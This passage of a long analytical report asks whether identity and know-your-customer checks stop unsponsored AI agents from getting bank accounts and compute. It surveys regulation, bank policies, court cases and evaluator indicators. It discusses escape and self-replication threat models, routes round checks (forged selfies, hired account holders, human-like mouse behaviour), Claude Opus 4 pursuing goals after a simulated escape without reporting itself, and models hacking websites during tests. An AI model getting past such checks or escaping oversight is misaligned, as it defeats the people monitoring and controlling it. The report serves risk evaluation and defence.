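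Her reply answers the security objection as long as the government waits for a strong tool. It also confirms that the bill wouldn't stop an unsponsored agent, because no bank or cloud company would have to ask for a code.

Äripäev's *Vahtras tahab AI-agentide eelnõuga kiiresti edasi liikuda, kriitikud tõmbavad pidurit* (2026) reports that the consultation on the bill lasted only 12 days, and ERR News adds that no ministry approved the bill by the deadline. The government had hoped to send it to the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, by early November, but the cabinet agreed to it only after that date. There appear to be no reports yet of a vote in the Riigikogu.

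### Law and guidance elsewhere

No other large jurisdiction appears to make people register individual agents. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to enter them in a public database, but one entry covers a whole product, however many agents customers run with it. The Act also requires providers to design AI systems so that people talking to one know it is an AI. An agent that phones a bank's call centre should therefore disclose that it is an AI. This duty falls on the provider, and it won't help if someone has modified the agent to hide that fact.

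China requires many companies that offer generative AI to the public to file details of their algorithms with the state. The filings register services and their providers. An older law does more to hinder an agent seeking resources. Since 2017, it has required phone companies, internet providers and domain registrars to collect their users' real identities. The law applies to everyone who signs up, so it works even if the company doesn't know that an agent is applying.

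Most other official work on agents is guidance. In January 2026, Singapore published a voluntary framework that encourages organisations to give agents identities they can trace to a responsible person or department. In the United States, NIST has begun work on how agents should identify themselves and prove their authority, but private companies don't have to follow its standards unless a law or contract requires it. British regulators have mainly explained how existing data-protection and consumer law applies to businesses that use agents.

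### How a know-your-agent check works

Private companies have moved faster than governments. Identity firms now sell know-your-agent checks that let a business see which agent is acting, for whom and with what authority. The details differ between firms, but the basic design resembles the signed statement from Marta's wallet, except that a company, not a state, vouches for her.

Marta first passes an ordinary identity check with the company and confirms which agent works for her. The company then signs a record that ties the agent's public key to a customer number, a spending limit and an expiry date. When the agent places an order, the shop checks the record and the agent's key, and asks the company whether it has revoked the record. The shop doesn't need to learn Marta's name, but the company can identify her if there is fraud.

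The shop now knows that whoever holds the private key has Marta's permission. It doesn't know which model is running, because Marta could give the key to a different agent the next day. If a thief copied the key, the thief's agent would also pass as hers. Some checks, like the card networks' approved-agent schemes, verify the company behind the software and reveal less about its user. Verifying the owner doesn't make an agent reliable either. Meelis Kull, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Tartu, favours codes that link agents to people, but told ERR News that identity doesn't protect against mistakes, so owners must be able to withdraw their permission.

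A know-your-agent check is only as strong as the identity check it starts with. One of the RentAHuman offers paid $3 to $5 for passing a cryptocurrency exchange's KYC check. If an agent could hire someone to register it at that price, it would be better off than before, because shops would have a reason to trust it. If one person registered 50 agents, the company could limit the damage by noticing this and revoking all 50 records at once, provided that shops checked for revocation at every purchase.

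### Banks that block outside agents

Banks mostly exclude outside agents instead of verifying their identity. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an October article for the news site Axios, reported that major American banks were finding outside AI agents in customers' accounts. In most cases the customer had given the agent a username and password without the bank's agreement, since most banks require people to log in themselves. Some banks had also noticed agents phoning call centres or apparently acting without instructions from the user.

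The reports of agents acting on their own come from unnamed sources. Morgan Stanley's spokesperson said the bank had not seen rogue agents on its platforms, and Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* notes that nobody has confirmed any customer losses. The restrictions are better documented. The details below come from Mills and two IBTimes UK articles, *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* and *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*.

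| Firm | Policy on outside agents, October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | Blocks them from its platforms |
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks those that try to log in with a customer's credentials |
| Citi | Allows no logins or transactions, but lets customers share read-only data through approved companies |
| Bank of America | Limits access to consumer deposits while it works out who is liable for payments that agents authorise |
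| Charles Schwab (a broker) | Blocks unauthorised agents and is developing a connection for viewing balances but not moving money |

The banks are mainly worried about sponsored agents that exceed their instructions, but the same blocks could catch an unsponsored one. An agent that has opened an account under a false name still has to log in to manage it, so a bank that missed the forged passport has another chance to detect the agent. But the agent may not need to log in often, because once it has a debit card number it can pay a server company without visiting the bank's website.

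Banks disagree about how well they can spot agents. According to Mills, many can't tell whether an agent is following its user's instructions, and one executive said the bank struggled to distinguish an authorised agent from one that had gone rogue and broken in. But a banking source told Reuters that banks typically spot and block transactions by agents using customers' credentials. Both could be right, because noticing that software is operating an account is probably easier than working out who sent it. However, the Reuters source could not have known about agents that banks failed to spot.

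The same problem affects one of the few figures a financial firm has given for agent traffic. According to Rick Wurster, who runs Schwab, the broker turns away the best-known agents only some "tens and twenties" of times a week, which is very few for a firm with tens of millions of accounts. In Mint's *JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo tighten controls*, he suggests that people aren't yet using agents this way for their finances. He may be right, or Schwab may be failing to detect most of the attempts.

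### Amazon v. Perplexity

In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity to keep its AI agent off Amazon's site. The agent, an assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, can log in to a shopper's Amazon account and place orders. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes a precedent that favored Amazon. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a platform could withdraw another company's access even if users had willingly shared their passwords. A company that continued after a warning letter violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily banned Perplexity's assistant from Amazon.

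On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the ban. The hacking law punishes whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges read this as referring to a person, then asked which person or company was accessing Amazon. The answer depended on how Comet works, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. Comet runs on the shopper's own computer. The assistant sends screenshots from there to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next but never connect to Amazon's servers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) quotes the court as saying it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers".

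Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The decision concerned only the temporary ban, and the court sent the case back to the district court for further proceedings.

The ruling doesn't oblige Amazon to serve agents. Amazon can still try to enforce its terms of service, and the court's reasoning about "access" doesn't prevent it from blocking agents by technical means. The outcome might be different for an agent that logs in from its maker's servers, because the maker's computers would then connect directly to Amazon's. The case suggests that American hacking law may give banks little help against the maker of an assistant that runs on a customer's laptop, at least in the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers. Banks would have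 to rely on their contracts with customers and on detecting the agent.

This reasoning treats an agent as a tool and its user as the one who accesses the website, so it is unclear who accesses the site when the agent is unsponsored and has no user. A court might hold responsible whoever released the agent or profits from it. But suing that person wouldn't by itself shut the agent down, so a business would still need to recognise the agent and refuse to serve it.

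### Refusing agents that declare nothing

The main objection to relying on registration is that it binds only those who comply. If businesses serve unregistered visitors as before, an unsponsored agent can ignore the register. A simple calculation shows how much a register could add if businesses also tried to detect undeclared agents.

Suppose a bank gets a million logins a month, each from a different visitor. People make 990,000 of them, agents with honest owners make 9,990, and unsponsored agents make 10. The bank's software flags 90% of undeclared agents, and wrongly flags 1% of people. The bank refuses everyone it flags. (All these numbers are invented.)

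| Policy | Unsponsored agents refused, of 10 | People and honest owners' agents refused |
|---|---|---|
| Register but no detection | 0 | 0 |
| Detection but no register | 9 | About 18,900 |
| Detection, with 90% of honest owners' agents registered | 9 | About 10,800 |

The register makes it easier for the bank to refuse undeclared agents, because most honest owners can register theirs instead. Without it, a bank that refused every agent it detected would anger thousands of customers who had chosen to use one. Perplexity's spokesperson, quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, called that choice a right of internet users. The register doesn't, however, help the bank catch more unsponsored agents.

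But even if every honest owner registered, the bank would refuse 9,900 people to stop nine agents. In practice it would probably ask for a fingerprint or a code from their phone instead, which would take most people a few seconds. This would be harder for an agent with no person to help it, unless it controlled the phone number.

Repeated logins favour the bank, because an agent must escape detection every time to keep using an account. If the bank detected only 10% of an agent's logins, and each login was an independent chance, it would have detected about 79% of such agents by their fifteenth login. At account opening the agent has the advantage, because it can apply to many banks and has to escape detection at only one.

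BioCatch, which sells fraud detection to banks, says that nearly half of the agent interactions it detected came at account opening. If the same is true at other banks, software that checks for agents only at login will miss many of them when banks check identity. However, BioCatch benefits if banks worry about agents, and its figure excludes agents it didn't detect. Many of those it did detect may have been filling in forms for honest customers. The figure doesn't measure how many were unsponsored or how many got an account.

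Detecting an agent like Comet's assistant is difficult because it uses the customer's own computer and internet connection. The bank has to judge the visitor's behavior, such as how they type or move the mouse. Some evidence suggests this can work, since Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse in Song and colleagues' CAPTCHA tests when they also checked its clicks and drags. But that agent wasn't built to move like a person, and someone who wanted to evade a bank's software could try to build one that was.

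A business can keep out undeclared agents without detecting them by serving only visitors who prove who they are. An Estonian bank that requires an ID card and PIN doesn't need to tell people from programs, because an agent with no card can't get in. The same policy would be much harder to introduce at a small server company whose customers now give only an email address. Honest customers would lose their anonymity, people without a suitable credential would lose access, and many in both groups would move to a competitor.

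The remaining weakness is that people can lend their ID cards to agents. Ansper points out that an Estonian can already plug an ID card into the computer where an agent runs and give the agent the PINs. The bank would see a genuine card and a correct PIN whether the owner lent them for convenience or the agent paid for them. Suppose honest owners could instead get their agents a separate key with limited powers. A bank that noticed software using a person's own card would then have better reason to suspect fraud, and could freeze the account until the cardholder explained.

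## Indicators that identity checks no longer block agents

Evaluators usually have to rate a model before its release and without access to banks' fraud records. To know what a failed identity check would change, they first need to know how much of the rating depends on it.

### How much weight the checks carry today

Identity checks can support a low rating through an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe in some respect because it can't do something the danger requires. The AI Security Institute built RepliBench partly to supply evidence for such arguments. The Institute divided autonomous replication into tasks by adapting fault tree analysis, an engineering method for tracing which combinations of events lead to a failure. It reasons that a model that can't perform all the tasks probably can't replicate, "under the model we are considering".

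That condition matters because a score of zero on the KYC task rules out replication only if the agent has no other way to get machines. In December 2025 the Institute, by then called AISI, judged that models were still unlikely to replicate in real conditions. It gave two reasons, neither of which depends on banks: a model would have to complete several actions in sequence without anyone noticing, and models struggled with the later stages.

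Anthropic has relied more directly on outside companies becoming suspicious. Its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) assesses the risk that Claude Opus 4 would copy its weights to an outside server, then pay for or steal enough computing power to keep running. The only mitigating factor it rates as strong is the high chance of detection. Most of the reasons it gives for expecting detection concern Anthropic's own monitoring. For example, the model would probably reveal its plan in its written reasoning, and would fail visibly more often than it succeeded. The last reason is that an escaped model would find it hard to deal with its compute provider and any funders without arousing suspicion. Anthropic doesn't mention identity checks there, though they are an obvious way such a model could arouse a provider's suspicion.

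Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 gives these outside obstacles less weight. The reasons no longer include the remark about compute providers and funders, and three of the five ratings are lower.

| Mitigating factor for escape and independent operation | Claude Opus 4, October 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Strong | Moderate |
| Lack of inclination to escape | Moderate | Moderate |
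| Limited harm after an escape | Moderate | Moderate |
| Security of the weights | Moderate | Weak |
| Limited ability to fund itself and keep running | Moderate | Weak |

Anthropic still saw a substantial chance that an escaped model would run out of money or fail because of technical errors, even if nobody was trying to stop it. But it counted this only as a weak factor.

Anthropic published another risk report in August 2026. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) says its core argument on escape is that Anthropic would catch an attempt and that the harm from a successful one would be contained. He finds neither claim convincing. The argument as he presents it does not appear to rely on identity checks.

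If identity checks stopped working, Anthropic would lose a minor reason for its risk rating, which rests mainly on other factors. The checks matter more when those factors are missing, as with open-weight models. Nobody has to steal such a model, and its developer can't monitor downloaded copies. Anyone rating the risk that it could sustain itself has little to rely on except the limits of its abilities and outside obstacles such as identity checks.

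The February report also has a table worth copying, in which Anthropic lists the claims its assessment depends on and gives an example of what would undermine each. One claim is that the model has no new abilities that would defeat safeguards such as monitoring. A score above 60% on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing, would be reason to doubt that claim. None of the claims concerns funding or identity checks, but an evaluator who relied on either could add a row for it.

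### Eight indicators

An indicator is a published, repeatable observation that should raise or lower confidence that identity checks stop agents. Some indicators give early warning, and others prove that the barrier has already failed for some resource. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, makes a similar distinction for loss of control over AI in general. It uses "indicators" for behaviours that would be worrying if observed, including unauthorised resource acquisition, and "indications" for documented evidence that those behaviours are happening.

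The levels in the table below are proposals, and the delays are rough estimates of how long a change would take to appear in published data. The 3% levels come from the invented example in which an account pays for itself at a pass rate of about 2.7%, so an evaluator with real cost figures should recalculate them.

| Indicator | Kind | Publisher | Latest reading | Level that should change an evaluator's mind | Delay | How it can mislead |
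|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of injected forgeries that certified verifiers accept | Early sign | Testing laboratories, US Department of Homeland Security | 2.8% in one small university test of an uncertified system | 3% at a typical certified system, with no person performing for the camera | 6 to 12 months | The weakest banks may use worse systems |
| Price of a verified account in official reports | Early sign | Europol, FinCEN, police | $150 offered on RentAHuman in February 2026, which is not an official figure | Less than an account earns before the bank closes it | 6 to 18 months | Prices also fall when accounts close sooner |
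| Sign-ups that rely on another platform's check | Early sign | Stripe, Cloudflare and similar platforms | More than 60 providers, no banks | A bank opens accounts this way without its own check | Days | The number of providers doesn't show how many accounts agents open |
| Closure of photo-based routes at banks that accept wallets | Early sign, in either direction | The EU's anti-money-laundering authority, national supervisors | Still open; new EU rules apply from July 2027 | Confidence should rise if supervisors confirm closure, and stay put if the route is open in July 2028 | 6 to 12 months | High wallet use describes honest customers |
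| Registration rules with enforced detection | Early sign, in either direction | Governments, bank supervisors | Estonia's planned register is voluntary | Confidence should rise if firms must refuse undeclared agents and tests show that they detect 90% | 1 to 3 years | A register counts only agents that declare themselves |
| Compute on sale without an identity check | Proof, for that amount | Evaluators who make test purchases | $730 a month appears obtainable; $17,520 is plausible but unconfirmed | One purchase of the amount the model needs, kept for three months | Weeks | Advertised machines may not exist |
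| Authorised end-to-end test at a consenting bank | Proof, for that bank's check | AISI or another evaluator, with the bank | Zero on a simulated check in spring 2025, and no known live result | Three working accounts in 100 independent attempts | 1 to 6 months | A bank that consents may be stricter than one an agent would choose |
| An unsponsored agent holding a funded account | Proof | Police, banks, developers' incident reports | No known documented case | One case confirmed from account records | Months to years | The agent may have a hidden sponsor |

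Of these, an evaluator would learn the most from the authorised test, but it is easy to run badly. The bank would have to agree in advance, and its supervisor should know about the test. Staff who review doubtful applications shouldn't know which ones come from the agent, or they will look harder than usual. Any account the agent opens should stay open for at least a month with a little money in it, so that the bank's monitoring can catch what the entry check missed. The evaluator should also report refusals separately from failures.

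The test also needs far more than ten attempts. An agent with a true pass rate of 2.7%, the break-even rate, would have just under a 5% chance of failing 110 independent attempts in a row. A single success in 100 attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.4%, so it should lead to more attempts. Three successes in 100 would put the best estimate above break-even, but with a wide margin of error.

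The agent's setup can distort the result too. AISI spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions of an agent for cyber tasks, without changing the model, and the agent's success rate on one set of tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. An agent that fails a bank's check with its default tools might pass after similar work.

The level for the compute indicator depends on the size of the model. The eight-processor server at $17,520 a month holds a model of about 1,000 gigabytes. A 5,000-gigabyte model would need five such servers, at $87,600 a month, and fewer anonymous sellers could supply them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a proposal for cloud companies to verify the identity and plans of customers who want more than a set amount of compute, and to refuse those they haven't verified. The paper focuses on the compute needed to train frontier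 models. If a government set the threshold at that level, evaluators could be more confident that an unsponsored agent couldn't rent a training cluster, but five servers would probably fall well below the threshold.

The test buyer should look for the most lenient seller, as an agent would. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) points out that people already get around identity rules by choosing exchanges or stablecoins that enforce them poorly or are based in countries without them.

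A lightweight agent needs access to a hosted model more than it needs a server, and one company has made its checks on that access stricter. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic adds ID and selfie verification for selected Claude users* (2026) reports that since June, Anthropic has asked some Claude users for a government identity document and a live selfie. The requirement applies to certain types of account and to accounts that its systems have flagged. An agent facing this requirement could switch to another company's model, so the change should only slightly raise an evaluator's confidence that identity checks block agents, unless most sellers of comparable models add similar checks.

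An early sign is useful only if it arrives in time to act on. In its discussion of safeguards against misuse, AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders learn of a capability and when malicious people can easily use it. Evaluators have a similar interval between the first forgeries that reliably pass identity checks and the first agents that support themselves through the resulting accounts. If that interval is six months and laboratory figures arrive a year late, the warning comes six months after agents have begun supporting themselves.

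Proof can also come late. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic didn't notice that its models had hacked three real websites during evaluations until events at OpenAI prompted a large review of old records. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had logs that a bank would not have for an agent among its customers.

### When to stop relying on the check

An evaluator can make two mistakes. The first is a false alarm, when they stop relying on a check that still works. The resulting loss, F, might consist of extra tests or a delayed release. The second is a missed danger, when they keep relying on a check that agents can bypass, with a resulting loss of M.

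Let p be the probability that agents can bypass the check. The expected cost of no longer relying on it is (1 − p) × F, because the evaluator pays F only if the check still works. The expected cost of continuing to rely on it is p × M. The second is larger whenever

p > F / (F + M).

If a missed danger costs four times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% probability that agents can bypass the check, or odds of 1 to 9. A laboratory then reports a result that is six times as likely if the check has failed as if it still works. Multiplying the odds by six gives 6 to 9, or a probability of 40%. This is above the 20% threshold, so the evaluator should stop relying on the check, even though it probably still works. A result 2.25 times as likely under failure would have been enough to reach the threshold.

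Many published figures have a likelihood ratio close to one, meaning they are about as likely if identity checks block agents as if they don't, so they should not change a forecast. In PYMNTS's *79% of Firms Now Verify Identity at Login*, a survey of 350 companies, 63.2% of firms that offer loan applications report threats from agents and bots. Firms would report such threats whether the forged applications succeeded or failed. Trulioo, which sells identity verification, helped with the survey.

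The absence of reports is usually weak evidence that unsponsored agents don't hold funded accounts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that they do. If they do, there is a 20% chance that somebody will document a case within a year. If they don't, there is a 1% chance that investigators will accept a mistaken report. A documented case would raise the evaluator's probability to 69%, while a year without one would lower it only to about 8%.

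#### Choosing F and M

F depends on what the evaluator would do after they stop relying on the check. If they would only rewrite a paragraph and run one more test, M might be 50 times F, which puts the threshold at about 2%. If they would postpone a release for three months, F is much larger and the threshold rises. An evaluator can therefore compare the same probability with a different threshold for each response, and order the extra test at a much lower probability than they would need to consider a delay. At a probability of 10%, anyone who puts M at more than nine times F should already have stopped relying on the check.

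M is the harm that would follow from a bypass, which depends on what other safeguards remain. A developer that guards its weights well and monitors its models can use a lower M than someone assessing a model that anyone can download. M should rise if the developer's other safeguards weaken, even if nothing has changed at the banks.

People disagree about how much harm an escape would do. In both its October and February reports, Anthropic argues that a model that escaped and secured computing power would have less potential for catastrophe than most other dangers it considered. It adds that catching a model in the attempt might reduce risk by more than a successful escape would increase it. Mowshowitz sees no reason to assume that an escape by Anthropic's strongest internal model would be anything other than quite bad.

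Anthropic's own tests somewhat support a higher M. Claude Opus 4 tried to escape only in unusual situations, where testers had led it over many turns to believe that escaping was ethical. But once testers placed it on an outside server with altered instructions, it was very likely to keep pursuing the goals in those instructions. It was unlikely to delete itself or report what had happened, so an evaluator shouldn't count on an escaped model to stop itself.

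Evaluators should write down F, M and the levels for each indicator before they see the readings. Just before a release, the harm from a delay is easy to see and the missed danger is abstract, so F will tend to look larger than it did earlier. Mowshowitz makes a related argument about risk thresholds in general. He wants developers to honour them even when a breach seems not to count, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons to dismiss it.

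#### Indicators with a common cause

Multiplying the odds by each indicator's ratio is correct only if each indicator adds evidence that the others haven't already provided. Suppose forgeries start to pass more often, which is six times as likely if the barrier has failed as if it hasn't. The price of verified accounts then falls, which, taken alone, would be three times as likely if the barrier has failed. Multiplying starting odds of 1 to 9 by both ratios gives 18 to 9, or 67%.

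But the price may have fallen because forgery became easier. If so, an evaluator who already knows about the forgeries would expect cheaper accounts whether or not agents can use them. The second ratio should then be one instead of three, and the probability should stay at 40%. In general, an evaluator should ask how much likelier a new observation is if the checks have failed than if they still work, given the evidence already counted.

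A simpler method is to group the indicators by cause and count only the strongest one in each group. Forgery rates, account prices and the results of an end-to-end test all change when image generators improve, so they belong together unless the test relied on something other than generated images. Sales of compute without identity checks depend mainly on the sellers, so they form a separate group. Closing photo-based routes and requiring firms to detect agents could both follow from one new banking law, in which case they count as one piece of good news.

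If a trade magazine, a consultancy and an international body all cite one vendor's figure for deepfakes, the evaluator has one observation. A documented case reported in a police statement and ten newspapers also counts once, although the police statement may make the case more credible.

### Forecasts and questions that can be settled

AISI expected scores on its KYC task to improve substantially once models could use newer image generators. In its February report, Anthropic expected Claude Opus 4.6's limitations to restrict "somewhat" the model's ability to fund itself while it pursued other goals. Qu and colleagues think an agent that covers its own costs could exist in the near term. None of the three gave a probability or a date, so nobody can say later whether the predictions were right. The three questions below have dates and sources that would settle them. The probabilities are rough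 judgements.

One indicator is whether the AI Security Institute publishes a score above 50% for any model on RepliBench's original KYC task by 30 June 2027. The Institute's website would settle this, and the question should be void if the Institute publishes no separate score for the task. If it does publish one, a score above 50% is likely, at perhaps 80%, because the task asks only for two matching still images and image generators have improved a great deal since spring 2025. The result would show little about banks that use live tests, but if no model scored above 50%, that would suggest that something other than image quality is stopping the models.

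By 31 December 2027, will an unsponsored agent have kept at least $730 worth of computing power a month for three consecutive months? "When an identity check is a bottleneck" gives this example but no way to settle it. A yes should require the AI Security Institute, METR, a police force or a court to publish a finding, based on payment or server records, by 30 June 2028, which allows six months for slow reporting. The finding would also have to establish that nobody had knowingly lent the agent its accounts or money. The probability of a yes is perhaps 5%. Agents can probably buy that much compute without giving a name, but few could earn the money for it. Because investigators might never find one that did, a no would be weak evidence that agents can't do it.

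There is about an even chance that on 31 January 2028 at least five of the 20 largest banks in the EU, ranked by total assets in their latest annual reports, will let a new customer open a current account remotely with a photographed identity document and a selfie or video, without electronic identification. The banks' own instructions on that day would settle the question, since they are better evidence of what banks do than the text of the rules. By then the new anti-money-laundering regulation will have applied for six months and banks will have had to accept digital identity wallets for one month, but exceptions for customers without electronic identification could keep the photo route open.

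Conditional forecasts can also help an evaluator set the ratios used above. For example, forecasters could estimate the chance that the average price of a verified account halves by the end of 2027 if agents can open accounts unaided, and the chance if they can't. If the two estimates are nearly the same, the price is a poor indicator and the evaluator can stop collecting it.

### Wording for risk reports

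The claim that "identity checks limit the model's ability to acquire resources" is vague. It doesn't specify which resource the agent was trying to acquire, how much of it, or whether the agent had no sponsor or was using its owner's bank card. Gong's distinction that "capability is not authority" helps here. When someone lets an agent use their identity, the agent's authority changes immediately but its capability stays the same.

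Three grades would cover most cases.

| Grade | When to use it | Where it fits at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | The agent can't get the resource even with a principal's help, because every workable route needs a person at each use or the firms involved reliably refuse agents | No clear example |
| Blocked without a principal | The agent rarely gets the resource on its own, but can get it once a person or company lends it a legal identity | Probably accounts at banks that require a live test in their own app and check official records; probably clusters for training |
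| Not relied on | Agents can bypass the check, or the probability that they can is above the evaluator's threshold | $730 a month of compute; accounts at banks that accept a photographed document and a still selfie from any device |

The middle grade matches how some researchers want the law to work. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security problems in commerce by AI agents, proposes that anyone deploying an agent should first pass a KYC check that ties their legal identity to the agent's permanent digital identifier. The company running the infrastructure would monitor payments for money laundering, and the agent would count as an automated process with no legal duties. If every provider followed this scheme, "blocked without a principal" would describe an agent that nobody had deployed under their own name. Because the term would not cover an agent whose deployer passed the check and then disappeared,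 the grade should apply to the agent's situation when it is tested.

Hired people make the middle grade harder to award. A person who opens an account for $150 and hands it over lends the agent a legal identity but doesn't direct the agent or intend to answer for what it does. That person isn't a principal, so identity checks would not block an agent that could readily hire such a person. An evaluator who tested only forgeries should say so next to the grade, because readers will otherwise assume that the result also covers hired people.

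A check can be graded "not relied on" even if it will probably work. With M at four times F, the grade applies once the probability of failure reaches 20%. This makes the grade easier to use honestly, since evaluators can stop treating the check as a reason for a low rating without first proving that agents can open bank accounts. They can also keep recommending identity checks, which may stop many agents and many human fraudsters, without counting on them to stop the model under assessment.

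Each grade needs the resource, amount, period and date beside it. An entry might read: "Bank account holding $1,000 for 30 days: blocked without a principal. No successes in 110 independent attempts at two banks, March 2027. Hired helpers not tested." With these details, a reader can see what would overturn the grade, and another evaluator could repeat the test.

Grades should also expire. An evaluator could set a six-month limit, or withdraw the grade sooner if an untested model or image generator comes out. RepliBench's zero on the KYC task would have lapsed almost immediately under that rule.
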